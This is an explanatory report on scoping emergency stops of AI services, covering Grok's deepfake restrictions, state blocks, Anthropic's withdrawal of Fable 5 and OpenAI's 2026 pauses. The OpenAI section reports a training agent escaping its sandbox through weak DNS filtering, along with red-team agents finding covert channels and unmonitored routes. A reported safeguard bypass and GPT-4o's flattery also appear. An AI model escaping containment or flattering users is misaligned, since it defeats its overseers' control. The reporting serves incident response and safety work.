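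Malaysia and Indonesia were the first countries to block Grok (Ang, *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk’s Grok AI*, January 12, 2026). Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on January 12. California announced an investigation on January 14, and the European Commission followed on January 26.

On January 14, X announced broader restrictions, which differed in where they applied.

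| What X restricted | For whom | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, through the Grok account | All users | Everywhere |
| Creating or editing any image through the Grok account on X | Users without a paid subscription | Everywhere |
| Generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothing, through the Grok account or "Grok in X" | All users | Only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", as DW quotes the statement |

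Press reports sometimes treated these restrictions as one. AP, for example, began its story by saying that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people into revealing clothing in places where that was illegal, but the statement it quoted set no geographic limit on editing. The geoblock applied to generating images, and neither AP nor DW quotes anything that clearly distinguishes generating a picture of a real person from editing one.

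To apply the geoblock, xAI has to decide where such images are illegal, locate the user, and recognise requests for them. Suppose it has the right list of countries, correctly locates 97% of the users in them, and recognises 90% of the requests. If the errors are independent, it blocks about 87% (0.97 × 0.90) of the requests it should. xAI did not say which jurisdictions were on its list, so outsiders couldn't check even that.

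Even with perfect location data, the geoblock would also leave some people unprotected, because it depends on where the user is, and the person in the photograph may live somewhere else. A man in a country with no relevant law could make an image of a woman in Britain and post it on X, where her neighbours could see it. According to *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026), the British Online Safety Act requires X to protect people in the UK from seeing illegal content. That duty covers images made abroad, so X would have to block UK viewers from seeing those images as well as stop UK users from making their own.

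### What testers could still make

Journalists started testing the restrictions almost immediately. The Washington Times (2026) found on January 15 that free users could still alter images on X by clicking an image and choosing an edit button. The payment rule evidently covered requests addressed to the Grok account but not the edit button, which gave access to the same function.

After X restricted Grok on its own site, *The Guardian* tested Grok Imagine, the standalone image tool. Its reporters uploaded photographs of clothed women and asked the tool to show them in bikinis. LBC reports that the tool went further, making short videos of the women undressing. The reporters could still post the videos publicly on X with no sign of moderation, according to LiFO's *Το X επιτρέπει ακόμη την ανάρτηση σεξουαλικού περιεχομένου*.

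The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* describes the most detailed test, which Reuters ran. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and each other, and asked it to put the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They often told it that the person hadn't consented, was vulnerable, or would be humiliated.

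| Dates | Prompts | Sexualised images produced | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 14–16 | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| January 27–28 | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the 45 successful attempts in the first round, Grok had received a warning that the subject was particularly vulnerable. Reuters couldn't tell whether a change to Grok caused the lower rate in the second round, and with so few prompts the difference could well be chance. xAI didn't answer detailed questions about the results and repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies".

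The test shows that Grok as a whole remained easy to misuse, but it is weaker evidence about the geoblock because the published results don't separate the two countries. In one successful prompt, a reporter in London asked for an image of a colleague in a bikini and said the colleague wouldn't like it. A lawyer told Reuters that people who create non-consensual sexualised images in Britain can face prosecution. Britain may have been missing from xAI's list, the block may have failed, or the reporter may have used a version of Grok that the block didn't cover.

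Reuters also found that Grok's public account on X was no longer producing sexualised images on the same scale. This was an improvement, because publication on X had let the images spread so quickly. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused identical or nearly identical prompts in both countries, so their refusals did not depend on the reporters' location.

A June investigation by *Wired* still found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) reports that users had learned to describe what they wanted indirectly, and that Canada's privacy commissioner had not yet seen evidence that the new restrictions worked.

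Ofcom could not investigate how the standalone Grok service created illegal images, because the Online Safety Act doesn't fully cover chatbots. Its October 2026 update reports that the company, now called SpaceXAI, nevertheless restricted images of real people in revealing clothing on that service after talks with Ofcom in January. SpaceXAI later stopped "people with UK IP addresses" from viewing, making or sharing pornography with the service's image tools. If that restriction relies on IP addresses alone, a British user could get around it with a VPN. At the time of the update, Ofcom had still not decided whether X broke the law.

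### When a state imposes the block

An AI provider can refuse some requests and answer others, but a government that orders internet companies to block a site usually has to block all of it. The connection is normally encrypted, so the internet company can see which site a customer visits but not what she asks the chatbot there. It can block Grok's own website, but it can't block the Grok account on X without blocking all of X.

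| Measure | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| The provider blocks a feature by country | Requests that its software recognises, from users it places there | Requests through a VPN or a product that the rule misses |
| The provider closes the service in a country | All use by people it places there | Use through a VPN |
| Internet companies block the site | All ordinary access to that site | Use through a VPN, or inside another site |
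| App stores remove the app | New downloads from that country's store | Copies already on phones, and the website |

A state can block a system without the provider's cooperation and demand changes before it restores access. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines all blocked Grok. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on January 23, according to Dataconomy. Indonesia restored access at the start of February, after about three weeks. MARKETECH APAC reports that X Corp had promised in a letter to strengthen technical protections, restrict certain features, tighten enforcement of its policies and activate incident response procedures. Indonesia's ministry said that it would keep verifying these measures and could reimpose the ban, according to Marketing-Interactive.

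X announced its main restrictions within days of the first two blocks, but regulators in Britain, the EU and California were also pressing the company, so it is hard to say how much the blocks contributed. Governments also restored access based on promises that were difficult to verify. Malaysia and the Philippines had already lifted their blocks when Grok produced 29 sexualised images in Reuters' second round of tests. Reuters didn't test Grok in those two countries, and it may have behaved differently there.

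On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI complied by closing ChatGPT to users there. It reopened the service on April 28, after adding privacy information, a way to object to the use of personal data for training, and an age check.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 software developers in Italy and other European countries. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days after the closure and then recovered. Data on Google searches and on Tor, a network that hides users' locations, suggested a significant rise in the use of tools to get around blocks.

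Some developers probably regained access to ChatGPT this way, and others may have gone back to working without it. The data don't show how many did each, but they suggest that the restriction hurt legitimate users most at the beginning, before they had found an alternative.

DeepSeek was less cooperative. When the Garante asked in January 2025 how DeepSeek's chatbot handled personal data, the companies behind it replied that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. The Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, which kept new users from downloading it there but didn't remove it from devices that already had it. DeepSeek had also published its models, so people could still run them themselves.

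### A ban defined by a market

Since December 2, 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that nobody may place such a system on the EU market, put it into service or use it in the EU. A company therefore can't avoid the ban by keeping its servers outside the EU. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

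The ban also covers systems put on the market without reasonable safety measures, according to Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). This could include a general image generator such as Grok. A law firm quoted by 444 says the ban may cover ordinary generators if users can predictably obtain these images without substantial technical changes.

The ban had little visible effect on its first day. Agora Digitale Transformation, a German think tank, and Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested the ten "nudify" sites with the most visitors from the EU, using a realistic AI-generated picture of a person who didn't exist. Grüne (2026), the Austrian Green party, summarised the results:

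- nine of the ten sites were still online in the EU;
- none of the ten refused the picture;
- eight started to undress it without payment, and five delivered a nude image for free.

One day is too short to judge a law, and the Greens, who had campaigned for the ban, were calling for tougher enforcement. But the enforcement authorities were also not all in place. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* reports that Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed authorities to supervise the law, and that eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments.

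The sites' suppliers may be easier to reach than their owners. All ten sites used Cloudflare's network services, eight let visitors log in with a Google account, and at least five took payment through companies such as Visa or PayPal. If these companies withdrew their services, the sites would have difficulty operating anywhere. On the first day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to stop nudification apps from spreading through their app stores, search engine and social networks.

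The ten sites received more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, about 6.3 million of them from the EU. Even a perfect block on EU visitors would therefore have left about five in six visits unaffected.

People can also make these images without visiting a nudify site. AI Forensics tested the nine most popular image-editing models on Hugging Face, and seven produced a topless version of a photograph after a simple instruction, according to Dotekomanie's *EU chce zakázat AI svlékací aplikace* (2026). The researchers also put up an app that generated nothing and only recorded people's requests. It received more than 1,000 in a week. Nearly three-quarters were sexual, and 83% of those asked it to undress someone. A ban on finished apps could leave the models available to anyone who wants to build another.

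### Regions made of data centres

Engineers also divide a service into regions, here meaning groups of data centres, so that a technical fault in one doesn't stop the others. In the broker's incident, the provider could shut down the assistant's northern servers, which were handling the mailing. That might stop a fault that exists only on those machines.

Stopping the northern region might also move the mailing to another region. Large services often redirect requests automatically when a region stops responding (failover). If the fault is in the agent program and all four regions run the same version, the next region would continue sending renewal statements to the wrong people. To stop the northern region's work, the responder has to block its requests in every region, or turn off failover before stopping it.

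Failover can also overload the healthy regions. If all four regions run at 60% of capacity and one closes, each of the other three has to run at 80%. If all four were running at 80%, the other three would need about 107%, so some requests in the healthy regions would fail.

A fault stays inside one region only if the other regions don't depend on anything there. An AWS outage that began in the company's Northern Virginia region late on October 19, 2025, Pacific time, showed how hard this is to arrange. According to AWS, one copy of an automated program applied an outdated set of network addresses while another copy was deleting old sets. This left an empty address record for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. Software that looked up the address could not find the database, although it was still there.

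DynamoDB recovered in about three hours, but AWS took about 14 hours to get new virtual servers launching normally again in the region, because the systems that manage them had fallen behind during the failure. Many consumer services failed too, including the AI search engine Perplexity, whose chief executive blamed AWS.

Some of the damage reached other regions. Customers of Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, couldn't run queries with one type of login anywhere in the world for about an hour and a half. Redshift looked up users' groups through a service in Northern Virginia, even if the customer's data and servers were in Frankfurt or Tokyo.

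AWS also warned during the outage that updates to its access-control system might fail because they relied on the same region. If the office assistant runs in Frankfurt and a responder there urgently wants to withdraw an agent's permission to read a database, her change may have to pass through Virginia. In that case, the Frankfurt servers keep applying the old permission until Virginia recovers.

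The provider can reduce this risk by keeping a switch in each region that works without the others. It can test this in a drill by cutting off one region and checking whether responders elsewhere can still log in, impose a restriction and see it take effect.

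## When does a stop have to cover everyone?

A stop has to cover everyone when no narrower boundary would contain the harm, or when the operator can't enforce one. Four conditions can lead to this:

- the fault lies in a part that every user shares, such as the model;
- nobody knows how far the harm extends, and it grows faster than people can investigate;
- the right boundary depends on a scope key that the system doesn't record;
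- the operator has already tried a narrower boundary, and it failed.

A stop can cover every customer without shutting down the whole company. Asana switched off one server for all its customers and left the rest of its product running. An AI provider can withdraw one model from all its users and keep its other models running.

### A fault in a shared part, and rollback

Suppose the office assistant's provider replaces model v1 with v2, and v2 sometimes pairs clients with the wrong addresses. Suspending the broker would leave v2 running for the other 399 tenants. If the provider suspended each tenant only when it complained, every tenant could suffer the fault once. The restriction therefore has to be (any, any, any, any, v2), which covers v2 everywhere.

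If the provider has kept v1 ready to run, it can send the same requests to v1, and customers lose only what v2 added. Replacing a new version with the previous one is called a rollback.

OpenAI did this in April 2025. Its April 25 update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 as a quick remedy, then began a full rollback on April 28. OpenAI said the rollback took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

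Restricting some customers or regions would not have helped, because the flattery came from the model's training and could affect anyone who used it. The global stop caused little disruption because users went back to the version they had used the week before. They kept access to ChatGPT throughout and lost a few days' worth of changes.

Other rollbacks have more drawbacks. The provider has to keep the old version and enough servers to run it. If v2 saved its notes in a format v1 can't read, agents may lose track of unfinished jobs. Any flaw that v2 fixed also comes back. If the wrong addresses come from a bug in the agent program, changing the model won't stop them.

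### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 is the clearest case of a missing scope key. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was public, and its classifiers sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

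On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told government officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. The government acted within a day.

| Time on June 12 (Eastern) | Event |
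|---|---|
| Early in the day | Officials talked to Anthropic for hours and failed to persuade it to withdraw the model, according to an official |
| 1 p.m. | The government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic received a directive from the Commerce Department |
| About 10 p.m. | Users lost access to Fable |

The two sides' accounts of the warning are compatible but leave different impressions. The official described hours of attempted persuasion, while the Anthropic source described a sudden deadline, with no details about the threat beyond the words "national security".

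The directive required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says it covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic was already blocking foreign adversaries, according to Axios, so the order mainly extended the block to other foreigners abroad and to those living in the United States.

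Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately. Even a passport check might not have been enough. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that export rules treat lawful permanent residents differently from other foreigners, so the company would also have needed to know users' immigration status. Business accounts add another difficulty because a single account may serve thousands of employees. If one of them is a foreign national, the customer's American address doesn't establish whether a particular request is allowed.

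Anthropic therefore withdrew both models from all customers, including Americans, whom the order didn't bar. All its other models stayed available. Tech Policy Press remarks that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. That is possible, but the missing scope key and the immediate deadline are enough to explain the shutdown.

### What the government and Anthropic disagreed about

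The government regarded the bypass as serious. In Rozenshtein's summary, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner had demonstrated the bypass and that Anthropic had refused officials' request to repair it or withdraw the model. Sacks claimed that the bypass could make a cyber weapon work. Nolan (2026) reports that the administration was also concerned about unauthorised Chinese access. An official told Axios that the government didn't see other companies' models as national security threats because none surpassed Mythos's level.

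Anthropic objected that the directive gave no specific details of the threat and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of the bypass. As Anthropic understood it, the technique consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The model had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic also argued that no provider can prevent every bypass, so applying this standard across the industry would essentially halt the release of new models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

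Anthropic's later and more detailed account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), acknowledges that in one case Fable had produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. But in Anthropic's own tests, every model could produce the same demonstration, including the company's much smaller Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any normal defender would ask.

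If Anthropic's tests are right, withdrawing Fable prevented very little of the harm described in Amazon's report, because an attacker could have used one of the other models. The better argument for stopping it on June 12 was that nobody yet knew whether a trick that exposed one borderline ability could expose more dangerous ones, and Mythos-level skill could do damage quickly.

That argument supports a short pause while people check. The blogger thezvi roughly agrees in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, arguing that although there was no real bypass, Anthropic should still have taken Fable down when the government asked, because officials deserve some deference when they assert an emergency. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. A voluntary pause might have lasted days and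 ended when Anthropic chose. Anthropic's refusal kept Fable running for only a few more hours, and the company then lost control of when it could return.

### Reopening by organisation, then by capability

Access returned in stages. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a second letter that the Commerce Department sent on June 26. The letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It included no exemption for Fable 5.

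The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. This makes sense because the government had switched from restricting access by nationality, which Anthropic didn't record, to restricting it by customer organisation, which it did. Exempting the partners' foreign employees was essential, because otherwise Anthropic would still have had to sort people by nationality within each organisation. Fable, by contrast, had public users, who couldn't be covered by a short list of organisations.

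The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the system tells the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine programming, so the capability restriction that replaced the global stop still disrupts some legitimate work.

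The government could clear the model in stages, first for known organisations, then for the public after Anthropic had changed the safeguards and government researchers had tested them. Perez calls this a structured reopening and observes that current rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect it.

The controls lasted 18 days. Fable had been available for only three days before they began, so most customers could go back to the models they had used the previous week. That limited the damage, but developers still found Fable's disappearance "deeply jarring", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). CEPA, a policy institute, argues that the order hurt the cyber defenders it was meant to help and angered Europeans.

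In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig says companies should assess whether they need controls that establish users' nationality. Recording nationality would make a future order of this kind easier to follow, but it would also mean collecting and securing identity documents from a very large number of people for a restriction that might never come. It would be cheaper for providers to maintain a list of organisations they have already checked and ask a government to accept that list as the boundary of the restriction. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, complains more broadly that the United States lacks proportionate remedies for such cases.

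### OpenAI's pauses

The other two conditions led to OpenAI's pauses in the summer and autumn of 2026: harm was moving fast while its extent was unknown, and a boundary had already failed. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI chose the scope of each pause itself. The pauses stopped all internal work of a certain kind but let other work continue.

| Pause | What OpenAI stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
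| After the Hugging Face incident in July | Use of its most advanced models in research clusters, for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Research runs without those abilities |
| August | For two weeks, reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release; also its largest planned training run | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| September 20 to October 1 | Training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models | Customers' use, apparently |

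(In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training adjusts it according to its scores. The model may run code or use tools while it does so.)

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI could not be sure which other runs might contain an escape route. Examining each run while it continued would have given its agents time to find one. OpenAI therefore stopped every run with the risky combination of an advanced model and code or internet tools, then considered each workload separately. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company restored a more limited and secure way to execute code fairly quickly, while other work had to wait for further changes.

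By August 18 the two-week training pause had ended, but many workloads for the still unreleased Astra were waiting to move to better-protected systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. It restarted its largest planned run on August 28, according to its later *Path to Astra*. Resuming also required continued monitoring, which OpenAI had expanded and estimated used roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models used to generate their output.

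Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that on September 20, an agent in a training run got past restrictions that OpenAI had strengthened over the summer. The agent was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog, using stored copies of web pages. It exploited weak filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to ask an outside chatbot who the person was. The chatbot didn't identify the person and asked for more information.

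OpenAI's monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours. An automatic stop that staff expected did not happen, which caused confusion. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced that staff should pause any activity that seemed to have crossed a critical security boundary if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. The human decision took much longer than that, whether or not the rule covered this alert.

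Stopping the one run ended that agent's access, but other runs may have depended on the same faulty filtering. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. The pause covered every task and tool in its research on those models, but not everything OpenAI runs. The changes concerned research environments, which are separate from the ones customers use. OpenAI also announced that it had resumed "internal inference", meaning its own use of the models, which implies that customers' use had continued.

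OpenAI's findings during the pause support the decision to stop more than one run. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of the research environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's finding that these weaknesses let agents leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. Agents also found ways to communicate across boundaries meant to isolate them. Repairing only the DNS filter would have left these other routes open.

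Researchers gave the agents code and hints, so the test doesn't show how likely an ordinary training run was to find those routes. OpenAI also reported finding no route that an agent could easily use while hiding from the monitors. METR and Redwood Research had separately found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but that the groups had not verified the fixes.

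OpenAI ended the pause on October 1, after 11 days, and disclosed this on October 23. It had added two independent blocks, either of which would have stopped the September access. OpenAI itself judged its protections good enough to resume, and it concedes that future models may find other gaps.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, explains that the work done during a stop matters because lifting containment before removing the threat restores the conditions that existed before containment. OpenAI's repair in early July closed only the routes the company knew about, and it held for about a day. Before restarting in October, the company looked for unknown routes.

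Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers for accidental failures that unfold faster than people can respond. Operators install them in advance and can reset them quickly. He is writing about catastrophic loss of control, but the idea also suits smaller incidents. Halting every agent for ten minutes does little harm if the alarm is false, so operators can set a breaker to trip on weaker evidence than they would need for a shutdown of unknown length.

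### When the weights are public

Anthropic could withdraw Fable from everyone in under five hours because customers only sent requests to servers that ran it. Customers never had the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run a copy without asking the developer.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it no longer has an enforcement point that every request must pass through. It can close its own service and delete the file from its download page, but neither step affects copies people already have. A government order to the developer has the same limit. Several other people can still restrict some of the use.

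| Who acts | What they can stop | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own hosted service, and downloads from its own page | Copies elsewhere |
| Download site | New downloads from that site | Existing copies, and other sites that offer the file |
| Company that runs the model for customers | Those customers' use of its service | Use through another host or a private copy |
| User | Their own copy | Everyone else's |

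Suppose 1,000 companies use a public model through three cloud hosts, and another 200 run their own copies. If only one host withdraws the model, its customers can move to the other two. If all three withdraw it, the 1,000 companies lose their usual access, although any of them could download a copy and run it, and the other 200 are unaffected. Withdrawing the model would still be worthwhile if most of the harm came through the hosts' services, and each host can enforce the withdrawal because it knows which model its machines are running.

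*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) examines what governments would need for a coordinated halt to dangerous AI work. It concludes that once the public or malicious actors have a powerful model's weights, preventing their use becomes very difficult, so most of the measures it lists come before release. It finds no technological obstacle to limiting open release or giving access only to selected users. Securing weights against theft needs significant further work. There are no working prototypes yet of models that run only on particular hardware or that nobody can retrain for dangerous purposes. These feasibility ratings are preliminary estimates.

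After a model is released, a government could try to control computers instead of the model, for example by monitoring large data centres. That would reach some users who had never dealt with the developer. It would work less well for a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer, and Barnett and colleagues rate the technology for monitoring consumer hardware as immature. Monitoring would also put many people's unrelated work under surveillance.

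The developer can still publish a corrected version or a warning, but how much that helps depends on whom the fault harms. If a public model leaks its users' data, most users have a reason to install the correction, and a clear notice may prevent much of the harm even though the developer can't force them to act. If the model is good at breaking into other people's systems, the person with the copy may be the one who needs to be stopped, and he has good reason to keep the old version.

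## What do many fine-grained switches cost to run, and how do they fail?

A fine-grained switch takes little work to create but a lot to maintain, because staff have to test it, decide which rule applies when two conflict, and remember to lift the restriction afterwards. Most switches share one system for distributing settings, so a mistake in a restriction on one customer can reach every server.

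### Counting the switches

If each level has its own switches, the office assistant needs 423: 12 for capabilities, 6 for connectors, 400 for tenants, 4 for regions and 1 for the whole system. That number is manageable because the 400 tenant switches can run the same code with different IDs.

The number of possible rules grows quickly once responders can combine entries. With 12 capabilities, 6 connectors, 400 tenants and 4 regions, there are 115,200 possible rules that name one of each. Only 20,800 of those combinations exist in the assistant, because most capabilities work through just one connector. The other 94,400 rules, more than four in five, match nothing. A tired responder can create one by picking "send email" from one menu and "calendar" from the next, so the menus should offer only combinations that exist.

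Testing is a bigger problem. If each of the 423 switches can be on or off, the assistant has 2⁴²³ possible states, a number with 128 digits. Even testing each pair of switches just once would take 89,253 tests, or about 62 days at a minute each.

Software teams have long used similar switches, called feature toggles, to release new functions gradually. *On the Removal of Feature Toggles* (Hoyos, Abdalkareem and colleagues, 2021) cites advice to test only the combinations a team expects to use in production, and one company's experience that its toggles rarely overlapped. Testing only the expected combinations works for new features but works badly for emergency switches, because nobody expects to use them until something goes wrong.

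The provider can instead test one switch of each kind. A single test tenant can stand in for all 400, which leaves 24 switches and 276 pairs, or less than five hours of testing. The risk is that the provider may wrongly treat different kinds of switches as the same.

### Rules that conflict or outlive their purpose

Suppose a tenant's administrator allowed email last year, and a responder now blocks email for everyone. If the most specific rule takes precedence, that tenant's agent keeps sending email. If the newest rule takes precedence, a colleague's routine change ten minutes later could turn email back on.

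Restrictions are safer when a denial overrides every permission. The result then doesn't depend on the order in which people imposed the restrictions, and lifting one leaves the others in force. Kindo's group permissions and Microsoft's hooks don't follow this rule, so an old permission can override a new ban.

The drawback is that adding a permission can't create an exception to the ban. If one tenant is a hospital that needs email for appointment reminders, the responder has to rewrite the ban to cover every tenant except the hospital. In a system that can only match exact values, that could take 399 separate rules, one for each of the other tenants.

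Fairvisor, which sells software for controlling traffic to online services, puts emergency restrictions ahead of all its other rules. Each entry in its *Kill Switches* names a scope key and an exact value, such as one tenant's ID, and can include a path, a reason and an expiry time. The software checks the expiry at every request, so a restriction ends on time even if nobody updates the settings.

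Fairvisor also has an override for emergencies caused by the switches themselves, which disables all of them at once for every tenant. If 30 restrictions are active and one is wrong, using the override to correct it also lifts the other 29. Deleting the faulty entry would take a little longer but leave the rest working.

Expiry dates help because people forget to lift restrictions. If the provider imposes five a week and forgets to lift one in ten, it will have 26 unnecessary restrictions after a year. Hoyos and colleagues studied 12 open-source projects and found that developers removed 75% of the toggle code within 49 weeks but never removed some of it. They also cite a study of Google's Chrome browser, in which 53% of the toggles meant to be short-lived were still there more than ten releases later.

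These figures measure how long switches stay in the code, not how long a restriction stays on. An emergency switch should remain available for years, although each use of it should end. But old switches can be dangerous. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $460 million after reusing an old toggle and incorrectly deploying the code behind it.

An expiry date can also end a restriction too soon. If the email ban expires at 2 a.m., before the fault is fixed, the wrong statements start going out again. Each restriction therefore needs an owner who is warned before it expires and decides whether to renew it. Fairvisor's *Runbook* recommends that responders start with the smallest scope and a short expiry, and that before they switch a restriction on, they choose who will reverse it. It also tells them to check that traffic outside the scope still works.

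Recording why a capability was switched off serves the same purpose. Without that record, a sales manager who finds email switched off may know how to turn it back on but not whether doing so is safe.

### Three outages caused by changes to settings

In 2025, Google and Cloudflare had three large outages between them after sending faulty settings through systems that reached their whole networks. No AI model failed in these outages, but they are relevant to AI restrictions because an AI provider sends its restrictions through the same kind of system, from a control plane to many enforcement points.

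| | Google Cloud, June 12 | Cloudflare, November 18 | Cloudflare, December 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A quota policy with blank fields | An oversized file used for detecting bots | Switching off an internal test tool |
| Spread | Worldwide within seconds | Every machine on the network, with a new file every five minutes | Every server within about a minute |
| What failed | Requests to Google Cloud, Workspace and Security Operations | Most of the company's core traffic | Sites that carried about 28% of its web traffic |
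| Duration | Up to 2 hours 40 minutes in the slowest region, longer for some products | About 3 hours for most traffic, nearly 6 in all | 25 minutes |

Google runs a program called Service Control that checks whether each request to its cloud services is authorised and within the customer's quota. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), the status page of a customer whose checkout failed during the June 12 outage, reproduces Google's full report. On May 29, Google added a new quota check and released it one region at a time. The release caused no problems because the check's faulty code would run only when a certain kind of policy appeared, and none did. On June 12, a policy of that kind arrived with blank fields. Google's systems copied it to every region within seconds, and Service Control began crashing in all of them.

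Engineers had built a "red button" to turn off the new check. They identified the cause within 10 minutes and had applied the button in every region within 40. It worked, but it took far longer to spread than the fault had. In the region us-central1, the restarting programs then all queried the same database at once and overloaded it. The office assistant's provider could cause a similar surge by lifting an email restriction while hundreds of agents are waiting to retry.

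The outage also took down Google's page for reporting outages, so Google's first notice appeared about an hour late. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud and lost that too. BTW Media's *One policy, every region* says the outage did not directly affect existing streaming and infrastructure resources, but that running applications become fragile when they can't create new machines or change their settings.

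Google promised to copy such data gradually, leave new checks off by default, and let requests through when a check fails. Letting requests through makes sense for quotas, because a few hours of excess use may do less damage than an outage. The same policy would be dangerous for the broker, because if the enforcement point crashed, the remaining emails would go out.

Cloudflare relays traffic between websites and their visitors and blocks attacks on the way. Its November outage began when it tried to make database permissions more fine-grained, so that one user's bad query would affect fewer others. The change caused a different query to return duplicate rows. Cloudflare used that query to build a file for a machine-learning model that estimates whether a visitor is a bot. The duplicates pushed the file past a limit of 200 entries, and the software that routes customers' traffic crashed when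 it tried to load the file.

For a while, the system produced a good file on some runs and a bad one on others, so the network repeatedly recovered and failed. Engineers at first suspected an attack. Most customers who weren't already logged in couldn't reach Cloudflare's dashboard, because the login page depended on a service that had also failed. On an older version of the routing software, traffic kept moving but every visitor received a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked bots turned away real people.

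Cloudflare (2025) called this outage its worst since 2019 and promised more global kill switches, among other fixes. Seventeen days later, one of its existing kill switches took down part of its network.

On December 5, Cloudflare's engineers were gradually increasing how much of each request its firewall could inspect, to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, popular software for building websites. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, and customers didn't depend on it, so the engineers switched it off.

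That instruction went through a configuration system that reaches every server within seconds. The tool relied on a rule with the action "execute", which runs a second set of rules. Staff had used the kill switch several times before, but never on this kind of rule. The software correctly skipped the second set, but then tried to read its results, which didn't exist, and returned an error instead of the customer's web page. The failure affected only customers who used both an older version of the software and a common set of firewall rules.

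The restriction applied only to an internal tool with no customers, yet it disrupted more than a quarter of Cloudflare's web traffic. Cloudflare (2025) reports that staff followed the standard procedure and that the bug had existed for many years. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) describes the company as "burned by a system designed to improve reliability". A drill would have found the bug only if it had used an "execute" rule. The office assistant's provider must likewise decide whether it can learn anything about the other eleven capability switches by testing one.

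### What Cloudflare changed

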